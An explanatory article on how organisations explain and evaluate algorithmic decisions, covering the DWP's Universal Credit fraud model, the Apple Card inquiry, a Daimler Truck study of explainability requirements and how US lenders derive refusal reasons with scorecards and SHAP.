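According to the DWP, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. This figure is not recall. Picking 1 percent of requests at random would catch about 1 percent of the fraud, so a model that is 2.9 times as effective and flags 1 percent of requests would catch 2.9 percent. If it flags 10 percent, it would catch 29 percent. (The department says it combined low-risk and high-risk samples "in equal proportions" for the comparison. It presumably means the same fraction of each, because in a half-and-half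 sample the ratio could never exceed 2.)

Outsiders can't complete the calculation. The Department for Work and Pensions withheld the scale of the model's use, its architecture and the details of its data from the official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model had led to about 7,000 rejections over three years and directly saved less than £5 million. In July 2026, the department sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

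The DWP's statistics exposed a fault in the model. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but employees were only 0.58 times as likely to decline the older group's requests after a referral. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and promised to retrain it. The department could not run the same check for race or disability, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

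The count of correct referrals also depends on employees' judgement. The DWP treats a referral as correct when an employee declines the payment, so an honest claimant whom an employee wrongly turned down would count as a success for the model. Similarly, the 240 confirmed frauds in the insurance example depend on investigators' judgement, and any mistakes they make would affect every statistic based on their findings.

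### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose the insurance model flags a new claim with a score of 0.7. Of 50 earlier flagged claims with a similar score, 35 were fraudulent, or 70 percent. Since 50 claims are a small sample, the program should also show how uncertain the figure is. One common method is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n, it runs between the two values

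[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the result is 56 to 81 percent.

The woman who made the new claim has never claimed from this insurer before. Of 20 earlier flagged claims from first-time claimants, only 6 (30 percent) were fraudulent. The interval for that figure is 15 to 52 percent, which doesn't overlap the first interval. She belongs to both groups, and both figures are correct. Whether an investigator suspects her or expects to clear her will probably depend on which figure they see.

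Looking only at first-time claimants with a similar score gives a group that resembles her more closely, but a smaller group makes the estimate less certain. If there are only four such claimants and two committed fraud, the interval runs from 15 to 85 percent, which is too wide to be much help.

Each person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which group should count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hu traces to John Venn in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), data can reveal the average for a large enough group but never the probability for one individual. Group averages can still prove a model wrong. If the model predicts a fraud rate of 70 percent for a large group and the actual rate is 30 percent, the team knows the model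 needs fixing.

Better calibration does not remove the problem. Hu argues that a score calibrated within some groups still has no settled meaning for an individual, because that person also belongs to groups in which it is miscalibrated. She shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since any other model is miscalibrated for the group of people it got wrong. In the example, the 15 honest claimants among the 50 had scores of about 0.7 and a fraud rate of zero. Nobody could have picked out exactly those 15 in advance, but an ordinary description such as "first-time claimant" may cover many of them.

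*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the opposing view that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of people, so a user can choose a method designed to be calibrated on the sets that matter to them. This is sound advice for the insurer's engineers, who can decide that first-time claimants matter and correct the model for that group. It helps the claimant less, because the insurer decides which sets matter.

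The insurer can at least choose its comparison groups before it sees a claim and show the investigator all of them, including those that don't support the flag. Otherwise an employee who wants to defend a flag can search the records until they find a group with a high enough rate. This rule would prevent the worst misuse of the statistics, but the investigator would still have to weigh 70 percent against 30.

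### Two models with identical statistics

Even with a perfectly chosen comparison group, the statistics would not show how the model reached its score. Suppose the insurer tests one model that scores claims by the claimant's earlier claims and another that scores them by postcode. In this insurer's records, people with many earlier claims happen to live in the same few postcodes, so the two models give every claim the same score and flag the same 400. Their precision, recall and calibration are identical, as are their results in every comparison group and any differences in how they treat men and women or different ethnic groups.

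One of the 400 discovers that three claims on her record belong to another customer with the same name. The insurer corrects the record and runs her claim again. With the first model, her score falls and the insurer pays her, but with the second, nothing changes because she still lives at the same address. In both cases, the investigator's screen had shown that 35 of 50 similar claims were fraudulent. Nobody could tell from that figure whether correcting the record would change the result.

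Identical models of this kind are an extreme case, but experiments have found milder ones. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured how strongly language models relied on a field linked to group membership when making predictions about patients. Under one set of conditions, the models' accuracy differed by about two percentage points, while their reliance on the field differed by 16.7. Across conditions, errors and reliance were only weakly related. The study concluded that a single accuracy figure cannot replace a measurement of reliance.

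The same question arose with the British benefits model, which referred people from outside the UK 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, though employees declined the referred requests at about the same rate for both groups. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the model used nationality as an input or something correlated with it. The published statistics gave the IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, a reason to investigate, but it needed information about the model itself to answer the question. The DWP showed it classified information, partly during a visit, and the IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model.

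The insurer's two models will not always agree. If the insurer starts selling policies in a new region, claims history and postcode may no longer be correlated, in which case the models' error rates will diverge. This is a good reason to keep collecting statistics in the hybrid design. But the difference would appear only after one of the models had wrongly flagged a number of people, and the team would still have to examine the model to find the cause.

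Testing the model directly is quicker. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes letting people see what information a system used about them and run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs. The claimant with the wrong record could enter the correct one and see whether the decision changed, without needing a SHAP chart or any other account of the model's reasoning.

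Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that ordinary explanations would help her overturn the decision. For example, if a LIME explanation implied that a larger repair bill made a claim less suspicious, she could object that this was absurd. But her objection would show at most that the model is wrong about some claims similar to hers, and nearly every model is wrong about some cases. The researchers name three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards: incorrect information about the person, further evidence that the system never considered, and disagreement among equally good models.

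A team could also add a measure of disagreement among models to a hybrid design. Engineers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random seed. Suppose they repeat the process 100 times with different choices, and all the resulting models perform about equally well. If 70 of them flag the claim and 30 do not, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random from this process has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about it. This is because there is only one right answer given the information and the insurer's own threshold for suspicion, so either the 30 models that don't flag the claim are wrong or the 70 that do are.

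The result assumes that the inputs are correct and that the insurer has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The team also has to train many models instead of one. But the figure doesn't depend on any comparison group, because every model in the count was run on this claimant's own file. It still doesn't give the reasons for the decision about her. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that explanations and suggestions for getting a better decision also vary among equally good models, so an explanation given to a claimant might reflect chance differences in training.

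### Why a team might still prefer statistics

Statistics measure how reliable a model is, while a convincing explanation can make an unreliable model look reliable. The insurer could produce a SHAP chart for each of its 160 false alarms. The charts might list a high repair bill and a recently purchased policy, and they would look much like the charts for the 240 frauds. An investigator who knows that 4 in 10 flags are wrong has a reason to keep an open mind about each one.

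Tests with professional fraud analysts give this argument some support. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with an online retailer whose model scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved most purchases with scores below 500 and rejected those above 617, and analysts reviewed the ones in between. The analysts judged 500 transactions in each of several conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. Some explanations were deliberately random or irrelevant, as a control.

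An earlier experiment with the same analysts had seemed to show that explanations made them more accurate. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent of the purchases analysts really reviewed, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share and measured how much money wrong decisions would cost the retailer. Blocking an honest customer, for example, could lose a sale and future business. They found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on the score alone. This is an older result from a handful of analysts at one company, so explanations may still help elsewhere. But the two experiments show that a team can believe its explanations are useful because it measured the wrong thing.

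Newer experiments with explanations by language models had similar results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI system's solutions misjudged 54.2 percent of the incorrect ones, compared with 54.0 percent for people who also saw its reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that explanations substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. These experiments weaken the case for relying on explanations, but none of them tested post-decision statistics as a replacement, so an investigator who reads "35 of 50" might not judge claims any better.

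The other argument for the design is security. The data scientist who used it gave Habiba and colleagues the example of car-insurance fraudsters, who could exploit a detailed explanation. A counterfactual such as "We would have paid if the repair bill had been below €3,000" would be especially useful to them because it shows what to change in the next claim, while a statistic such as "Fraud occurred in 35 of 50 similar claims" does not.

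Some statistics are riskier to publish. If the insurer published its recall for each type of fraud, criminals would know which types the model is most likely to miss. An insurer therefore has the most reason to withhold the statistics that would best inform the public about the model's weaknesses.

An honest claimant needs many of the same details as a fraudster. The woman with three wrong claims on her record can correct the mistake only if she learns that the record counted against her. The data scientist accepted that some explanation might still be necessary because of users' concerns and possible legal consequences. As a compromise, the insurer could tell each claimant what information it holds about her, but not how much weight the model gives it. She could then correct false entries, and a fraudster would learn only facts about himself, though he might still guess which ones matter.

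Secrecy also makes it harder to hold an organisation to account. Trendall counted 17 fields in the DWP's transparency record where the department had withheld details, under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that people can challenge such an exemption when a department refuses a freedom-of-information request, but have no similar way to challenge it in the transparency record. A watchdog's private inspection, such as the IMA's, partly makes up for this by giving the public independent assurance, but claimants still don't get reasons.

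### The Apple Card investigation

In August 2019 Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card for which the bank made the credit decisions. That November a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference between his terms and his wife's. The entrepreneur suspected a black-box algorithm of discriminating against women, and complained that a customer-service agent could not explain the result.

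The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the regulator's analysis of the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. Its analysts used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant, to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. The two groups had similar outcomes. The regulator also reviewed the bank's policies and found no evidence of intentional discrimination.

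Only statistics could have settled whether there was a general bias against women. A married couple may share a bank account and still have very different credit records, for instance because only one of them is named on the mortgage, so one couple's credit limits can't reveal such a bias. An explanation of one woman's limit can't reveal it either, because the reasons listed could all be ordinary even if the model weighed them more heavily for women than for men.

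The finding was narrower than some readers may have thought, because the analysts compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics, which set aside any differences in those characteristics. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that income, assets and credit history often reflect long-standing racial and gender discrimination. A lender can treat equivalent applicants alike and still give women lower limits on average if past discrimination has left them with shorter credit records.

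Individual customers still lacked the reasons for their own terms, which left them confused. When the regulator asked about the people who had complained to it, the bank identified the factors behind every decision, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. American law required the bank to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. Customers in these cases went without reasons because the bank had no duty or procedure to tell them, not because the model was too complex.

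The bank also made customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. Within days of the public complaints, it dropped this rule, reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. Neither the increases, which the bank made under heavy public pressure, nor the regression, which concerned applicants in general, proves whether the women's original limits were right.

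The bank and Apple later published general information about how they assess applications. In June 2020 they also introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as reducing their card debt, and approves those who complete them. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the regulator's report in March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The programme resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it was for refused applicants, so it would not have helped the two women whose low limits started the investigation.

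It also would not have helped an applicant with a false entry on her credit record. The regulator cited a 2013 finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that 5 percent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, about 20,000 of the 400,000 applicants would have been affected. A regression treats a false debt as a real one, so it will not detect such errors if they are equally common among women and men. An applicant could order a free credit report and look for mistakes, but she would not know which entries had lowered her limit unless the bank told her.

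## Daimler Truck: writing a requirement for explanation

A company can avoid the Apple Card problem by writing an explainability requirement before it builds a system. The requirement states what the system must explain, to whom, and how to test it. In July 2026, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* reported how eight practitioners at the German vehicle maker Daimler Truck tried to write such requirements for a truck safety function. Habiba, who had led the earlier interviews with fourteen practitioners, also led this study. The participants could not agree on what an explanation was, which caused most of their later difficulties.

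### The function and its regulations

The function, Active Sideguard Assist, monitors the area beside a truck for cyclists and pedestrians the driver may not see. A long truck often drives straight into a junction before it turns, so a cyclist alongside may think it is going straight on. According to Daimler Truck's *Available now* (2021), the function warns the driver and, at turning speeds of up to 20 km/h, brakes the truck to a standstill if the driver does not respond. It uses the steering wheel's angle to determine when it needs to brake.

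According to Mercedes-Benz Trucks' *Safety assistance systems*, the current version covers both sides of the truck and warns the driver first visually, then both visually and audibly. In an American version, the trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking reports, a yellow triangle lights up on the pillar beside the windscreen and turns red if the driver signals or begins a right turn.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires trucks and buses to have systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists close to the front or near side of the vehicle and either warn the driver or avoid a collision. Since July 2024, every newly registered truck and bus has also had to meet UN Regulation No. 151, which covers blind-spot systems for detecting bicycles. The EU regulation separately requires most trucks and buses to have an emergency braking system that brakes automatically when it detects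 a potential collision. For pedestrians and cyclists close to the front or near side, however, a warning is enough, so the function's automatic braking during turns goes beyond what the regulation requires.

The UN text, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2023) reproduces, specifies exactly when the first signal must appear. In one test, a dummy cyclist approaches along the side of a stationary truck at 20 km/h. The signal must be on by the time the bicycle is 7.77 metres from the line of the truck's front. The bicycle travels about that far in 1.4 seconds, the reaction time the regulation assumes. In another test, a truck fails if a traffic sign sets off the signal.

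The regulation is much vaguer about understanding, requiring that it be "easily understandable" for the driver to relate the later warning signal to the potential collision. To check this, an inspector switches on the signals in a stationary truck and verifies that they comply. The regulation doesn't specify how many drivers the inspector should ask, or how many of them must understand.

### Three steps with eight practitioners

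The participants were three development engineers, two product engineers, two researchers and a safety engineer. They worked through three steps: elicitation (finding out what people need), specification (writing it down precisely) and validation (checking that the written requirements meet the need). At each step they split into three groups, each using a different established technique. They thought aloud as they worked, and the study team recorded and analysed what they said.

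After elicitation, the researchers and participants merged the results into a single document. The participants then changed groups and used this document for the specification step.

| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People understood explainability differently and had no shared terms for it |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | A few people dominated, and explainability got low priority |
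| Elicitation | Task analysis, which breaks work into steps | Participants struggled to say where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Specification | Structured natural language, which uses sentences with a fixed pattern | Requirements overlapped, varied in their level of detail and were hard to test |
| Specification | Use-case diagrams, which show who uses a system for what | Diagrams had no acceptance criteria and handled needs that affect many uses poorly |
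| Specification | Softgoal graphs, which show how goals help or hinder each other | Graphs were complex and required an early understanding of the whole system |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Vague requirements gave participants nothing to measure |
| Validation | Walkthroughs, in which a group reviews a document step by step | Requirements lacked detail and were hard to trace to their origins |
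| Validation | Compliance checks | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

During elicitation, participants' ideas of what counts as an explanation varied with their background and role. The brainstorming group drifted towards discussing familiar properties such as performance and safety, which are easier to measure. During specification, participants did not know how to make a requirement for explanation measurable. During validation, they often discussed whether a requirement was clearly worded instead of whether the explanation would help someone understand the system or make a decision.

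The choice of participants probably made validation harder. Only compliance checking involved the law, and no legal expert was there to interpret it. No truck drivers took part either. A researcher and two development engineers applied the user-feedback technique, so even a well-written requirement would not have been checked with its intended users.

Only two or three people used each technique, too few to tell whether one works better than another. The researchers, one of whom works at Daimler Truck, recruited everyone through their contacts there. They describe the results as preliminary. This was the first of three planned phases, and they intend to develop a new framework and refine it with the same practitioners. Another company might get better results by including lawyers and drivers.

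### How the first failure led to the others

Suppose one engineer thinks the coloured triangle is the explanation, a second expects a dashboard message after the truck has braked, and a third is thinking of a technical log for investigating faults. All three can accept the sentence "The system shall explain its warnings" because each reads it differently.

They disagree again when they try to specify a test. They could measure how quickly drivers recognise the triangle, ask drivers what the message meant, or check whether an engineer can reconstruct the event from the log. They can't choose a test without choosing one meaning, so they leave the test out. The people who validate the requirement then have no criterion to apply and can only discuss its wording.

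Leue and colleagues propose a more detailed definition of an explanation, which specifies who must understand what, in which context and for what goal. With this definition, the three engineers would see earlier that they disagreed on these points. Leue and colleagues also want an explanation to contribute "measurably" to understanding, but leave the measure to whoever builds the system.

The researchers at Daimler Truck likewise conclude that ambiguity during elicitation carried over into the later steps. This is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the later trouble the ambiguity caused, because every group worked from the same flawed document. A fairer test would give some groups a requirement that already named its audience and a pass mark, and check whether validation still failed. Participants could also take an ordinary requirement, such as a maximum braking distance, through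 the same steps. If they had trouble with that too, the techniques or the participants' inexperience would be partly to blame.

### Making one requirement testable

The requirement below includes details that "The system shall explain its warnings" leaves out. It is an invented example with illustrative figures, not one written by Daimler Truck or the study's participants.

A driver who has 1.4 seconds to react can't read a sentence, so during the turn the driver has to rely on the signals alone. Leue and colleagues point out that an explanation can also come before or after the event. The invented requirement therefore covers a message that appears once the truck has stopped.

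| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A qualified truck driver who has had only the usual introduction to the vehicle |
| Trigger | The truck comes to a standstill after an audible side warning |
| Content | What the system detected, on which side, and which of the driver's actions set off the audible warning |
| Time limit | The message appears within 2 seconds and stays until the truck moves off |
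| Pass mark for understanding | At least 54 of 60 drivers correctly answer three questions about the event |
| Pass mark for faithfulness | The message is correct in all of 100 staged runs on a test track |

A typical message might be "Cyclist on the right. Warning sounded because you steered right." To test whether drivers understand it, the team puts 60 of them through the event in a simulator, shows them the message and asks what the system detected, where, and what set off the warning. Some drivers may know the answers because they saw the cyclist themselves, so comparing them with a second group that gets no message would show how much the message adds.

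If exactly 54 drivers pass, the Wilson interval from the insurance example runs from 80 to 95 percent for the true share of drivers who would understand the message. A test with only eight drivers would give a much less precise estimate. Even if all eight passed, the true share could be as low as 68 percent.

The team also has to test whether the message is faithful. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) calls a claim about a model verifiable if its intended audience accepts some method as adequate for checking it. Here the team could repeat each run with one change. If the message gives steering as the cause, the test driver keeps the wheel straight in the repeat run, and the audible warning should not sound. A message that was wrong in 3 percent of cases would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 varied runs.

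The UN regulation lets manufacturers use several signs of an intended turn, including the indicator, but forbids them to rely on the indicator alone. If the driver both indicates and steers, either action may be enough to set off the warning. In that case, the repeat test would still produce the warning with the steering left out, even though the driver did steer towards the cyclist. The team has to decide whether the message should name both actions, and make the test match that decision.

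The requirement also serves only the driver. A cyclist hit by the truck would want to know why the function had not warned the driver or braked in time. The truck's event data recorder might hold part of the answer. The European Union has required these recorders in new types of truck since January 2026 and will require them in all newly registered trucks from January 2029. They store the status of the safety systems and relevant inputs from shortly before, during and after a collision. But the regulation provides for releasing the data only to national authorities, for accident research and analysis, and gives the cyclist no access of her own. Giving her an explanation would need a separate requirement and someone with a duty to explain.

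### A guideline for better drafting

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, June 2026) presents a guideline for writing explainability requirements. It lists ten properties of a good requirement, each with a writing instruction: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. To make a requirement verifiable, the writer should give measurable criteria, such as times or percentages. To make it complete, the writer should name the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

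The researchers collected candidate properties from published work and interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners which were most useful. They also built a tool around the guideline. A user enters something people need explained, such as a complaint from an app review, and a language model drafts a requirement. The model then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests corrections, which the user can accept or rewrite.

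Six practitioners tested the tool. Each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, and the average time fell by 23.5 percent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Part of this saving may have come from practice, since everyone wrote by hand first. Eighteen software developers then rated the requirements on a scale from −3 to +3. For how much a requirement would help them implement it, the median rating was 1.5 for the handwritten versions and 2 for those made with the tool. For quality of wording, the median was 1 for both. The ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either measure.

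These results do not show whether the guideline improves requirements, because the participants also used it when they wrote by hand, and no group worked without it. The developers rated the requirements only by reading them. Nobody built the explanations or tested them with users.

One of the lowest-rated requirements made with the tool was vague in much the same way as "The system shall explain its warnings". It called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check them. Another dealt with wrong quantities of juice in a shopping list, which is a fault to fix rather than something to explain. The tool had turned both complaints into neatly worded requirements that did not identify what the users needed.

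Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the guideline, although it was among the properties practitioners most often put in their top five. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. For example, a requirement could state that within 2 seconds of a warning, the display shall show the five sensor readings with the largest Shapley values. This requirement is unambiguous, complete and easy to verify, but a driver in the middle of a turn couldn't use those readings.

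The guideline would therefore help most with the second of Daimler Truck's three steps. It might help indirectly with the first, because engineers who have to name an actor and a trigger may discover that they disagree. But they would still have to settle the disagreement. The 26 seconds saved per requirement is also small compared with the time it takes to find out what drivers need.

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compared focus groups, interviews and a survey as ways to find out what explanations users needed from personnel-management software at a German IT consultancy. Interviews uncovered the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, and the study recommended combining them with surveys. When asked directly, however, users may agree that they want an explanation because they don't think of its drawbacks. Obaidi and colleagues cite research on this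 "why-not mentality". Truck drivers, for example, might welcome the idea of a message after every warning but stop reading the messages after a week, and a team would learn this only by testing the messages on the road.

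## Refused credit in the United States: reasons by the lender's own method

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. The law settles several points that the practitioners at Daimler Truck could not agree on, including who receives the explanation, what triggers it and when it is due. But lenders choose how to find the reasons, so two lenders can both comply and still give the same applicant different reasons.

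### What a lender must tell the applicant

In 1976, Congress began requiring lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, developed its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) with large banks. The framework lists three aims for the notices lenders send: to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, to help applicants find errors in their records, and to teach them what affects their credit.

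Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, a lender's statement of reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of the decision. This notice, which the industry calls an adverse action notice, can either include the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them.

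The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets these rules for refusals based on a credit score:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
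- No fixed number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

Under the last rule, an applicant whose notice lists "number of credit lines" doesn't know whether she has too many or too few.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), interpret the accuracy rule as a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. But neither the Act nor Regulation B clearly defines a principal reason, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan pointed out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

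The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select reasons from a credit score, and it gives two example methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example.

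### Reasons from a scorecard

To build a traditional scorecard, analysts divide each characteristic into categories and compare past borrowers who defaulted with those who repaid. Suppose 30 percent of those who defaulted, but 10 percent of those who repaid, were using more than 80 percent of their credit limits. The natural logarithm of 30/10, about 1.1, is that category's weight of evidence. The analysts then use a regression to determine how much each characteristic should count alongside the others, and convert the results into points. The lender adds up an applicant's points and refuses credit if the total is below the pass mark.

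The lender finds the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from a benchmark and ranking the shortfalls. In an invented example, a scorecard has a pass mark of 95 and two factors, credit utilisation (the share of her credit limits that the applicant is using) and account age. The applicant gets 30 points for utilisation and 20 for account age, so her total is 50 and the lender refuses her. Applicants just above the pass mark average 60 points for utilisation and 40 for account age, while all applicants average 40 and 45.

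FinRegLab reports that some lenders use a third benchmark, the highest score that anyone could achieve. If the maximum is 80 points for each factor, the three benchmarks give these results:

| Benchmark | Shortfall on utilisation | Shortfall on account age | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 | Utilisation |
| All applicants | 40 − 30 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 | Account age |
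| Maximum points | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 20 = 60 | Account age |

All three rows are correct. The first compares the applicant with people who were barely approved, the second with the average applicant, and the third with an ideal one. The difference matters to her because she could pay down her cards within months but can only wait for her accounts to age.

With just two factors, the lender would probably list both. A real scorecard can have more factors than the notice has room for, so the benchmark can determine which ones are left out. The reasons can also change even if the applicant's details stay the same. If the lender raises its pass mark, different people will be just above it, and their averages will differ. FinRegLab notes that lenders who use the maximum avoid this problem.

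The commentary's test for other methods does not resolve the conflict. A new method passes if its results are similar to those of either example, and here the two examples give opposite factors as the main reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a benchmark close to the pass mark. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with people it approved. A benchmark near the pass mark also shows applicants what they would need to qualify, while a comparison with the best customers might point to shortcomings that many successful applicants share. This is a good reason to choose the first example in the commentary, but lenders may still use the second.

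### Reasons from an opaque model

An opaque model has no table of points from which to calculate shortfalls. Lenders have increasingly turned to SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values, according to FinRegLab, which describes a typical procedure:

1. The lender chooses an explanation method and a reference group, which serves as the baseline.
2. The program calculates how much each input contributed, on average, to the difference in score between the applicant and the reference group.
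3. It adds up the contributions of inputs that belong to the same reason, such as several measures of late payment.
4. It ranks the totals and prints the top four or five reasons.

If a lender applied this procedure to the scorecard above, it would get the same shortfalls. Each factor contributes the same points whatever order the factors are added in, so its Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and the average. The two examples in the commentary therefore amount to one attribution method with two baselines.

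SHAP software often uses a random sample of the model's training data as its default reference group. FinRegLab found that many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal, while others use all applicants.

Grouping the inputs can change the reasons as much as the choice of baseline does. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the four largest contributions to an applicant's poor score all come from measures of late credit card payments, at 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. They would fill all four places on the notice if listed separately. As a group, they total 0.7 and take up one place, so the notice can also list credit utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

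A different grouping would change the notice. If the lender treated late payments on bank cards and store cards as separate reasons, each would total 0.35. Utilisation would come third, and the balances and the bankruptcy would tie for the last of the four places. The applicant would not learn about one of them, even though the model and the Shapley values had not changed.

Researchers also disagree about the addition in the third step. FinRegLab considers it valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when added together. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that the total generally differs from the Shapley value of the group treated as a single unit. Suppose a model deducts 12 points only if an applicant has a high card balance, high utilisation and a recent late payment. Each input's share is 4 points, so the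 two card inputs total 8. But if the program treats the two card inputs as one unit, that unit and the late payment get 6 points each. Both calculations account for all 12 points, and the commentary gives no reason to prefer either.

The online lender Upstart describes a similar procedure in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It sums the SHAP values within predefined groups of related inputs and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the application. It has also developed a way to determine the direction of an input's effect, which the commentary does not require.

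The direction of an input's effect is harder to describe with an opaque model than with most scorecards. FinRegLab gives the example of models that predict the lowest risk for people who use a moderate share of their credit, and higher risk for those who use very little or very much. Giving "credit usage too high" as a reason would be false for an applicant whose low use counted against her. Some lenders avoid the problem by constraining the model so that an input can affect the score in only one direction.

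### How much the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, brought wide attention to conflicts between explanation methods. The team compared six methods on four datasets, including one of German credit applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed. Practitioners often settled the conflicts with rules of thumb.

One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

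feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

Here A and B are the sets of k inputs that each explanation ranks highest. For the refused applicant in the earlier loan example, one LIME setting ranked debts and income highest, and another ranked debts and the late payment highest. With k = 2, the explanations share one of two inputs, so their agreement is 50 percent. Changing the setting would have changed one of the reasons in a two-reason notice.

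#### Tests of tools for lenders

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study conducted with FinRegLab, tested whether such tools could find the reasons for refusals. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers added several open-source tools. Every company explained the same four models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from real American credit records from 2009 to 2017. To test the refusal reasons, the researchers randomly selected 3,000 people whose predicted chance of default was above 10 percent, the study's threshold for refusal.

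The researchers tested faithfulness in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the inputs a tool had named, and checked whether the model would refuse them too. Second, they changed the named inputs in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they also changed randomly chosen inputs and inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

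Some tools did well on both simple and complex models, but others did no better than a random choice of inputs. The tools that did well on both all used a version of SHAP and selected the inputs that had increased the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of direction, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring direction is a mistake in a refusal notice because the tool can list a factor that strongly helped the applicant. A lender can therefore give bad reasons even when SHAP is accurate about the model, if it selects from the output in the wrong way.

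The successful tools often gave many of the same reasons, but these overlapped little with the reasons from the unsuccessful tools. The successful tools' reasons differed more for complex models, which spread one problem over many inputs. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers counted related inputs as the same.

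Blattner and Spiess could compare tools only with one another and with chosen benchmarks, since nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals. They also couldn't test the finished notices, because the company that supplied the data had hidden the names of some inputs. With complex models, even when an explanation was good, changing the few inputs listed in the explanation was often not enough to reverse the refusal.

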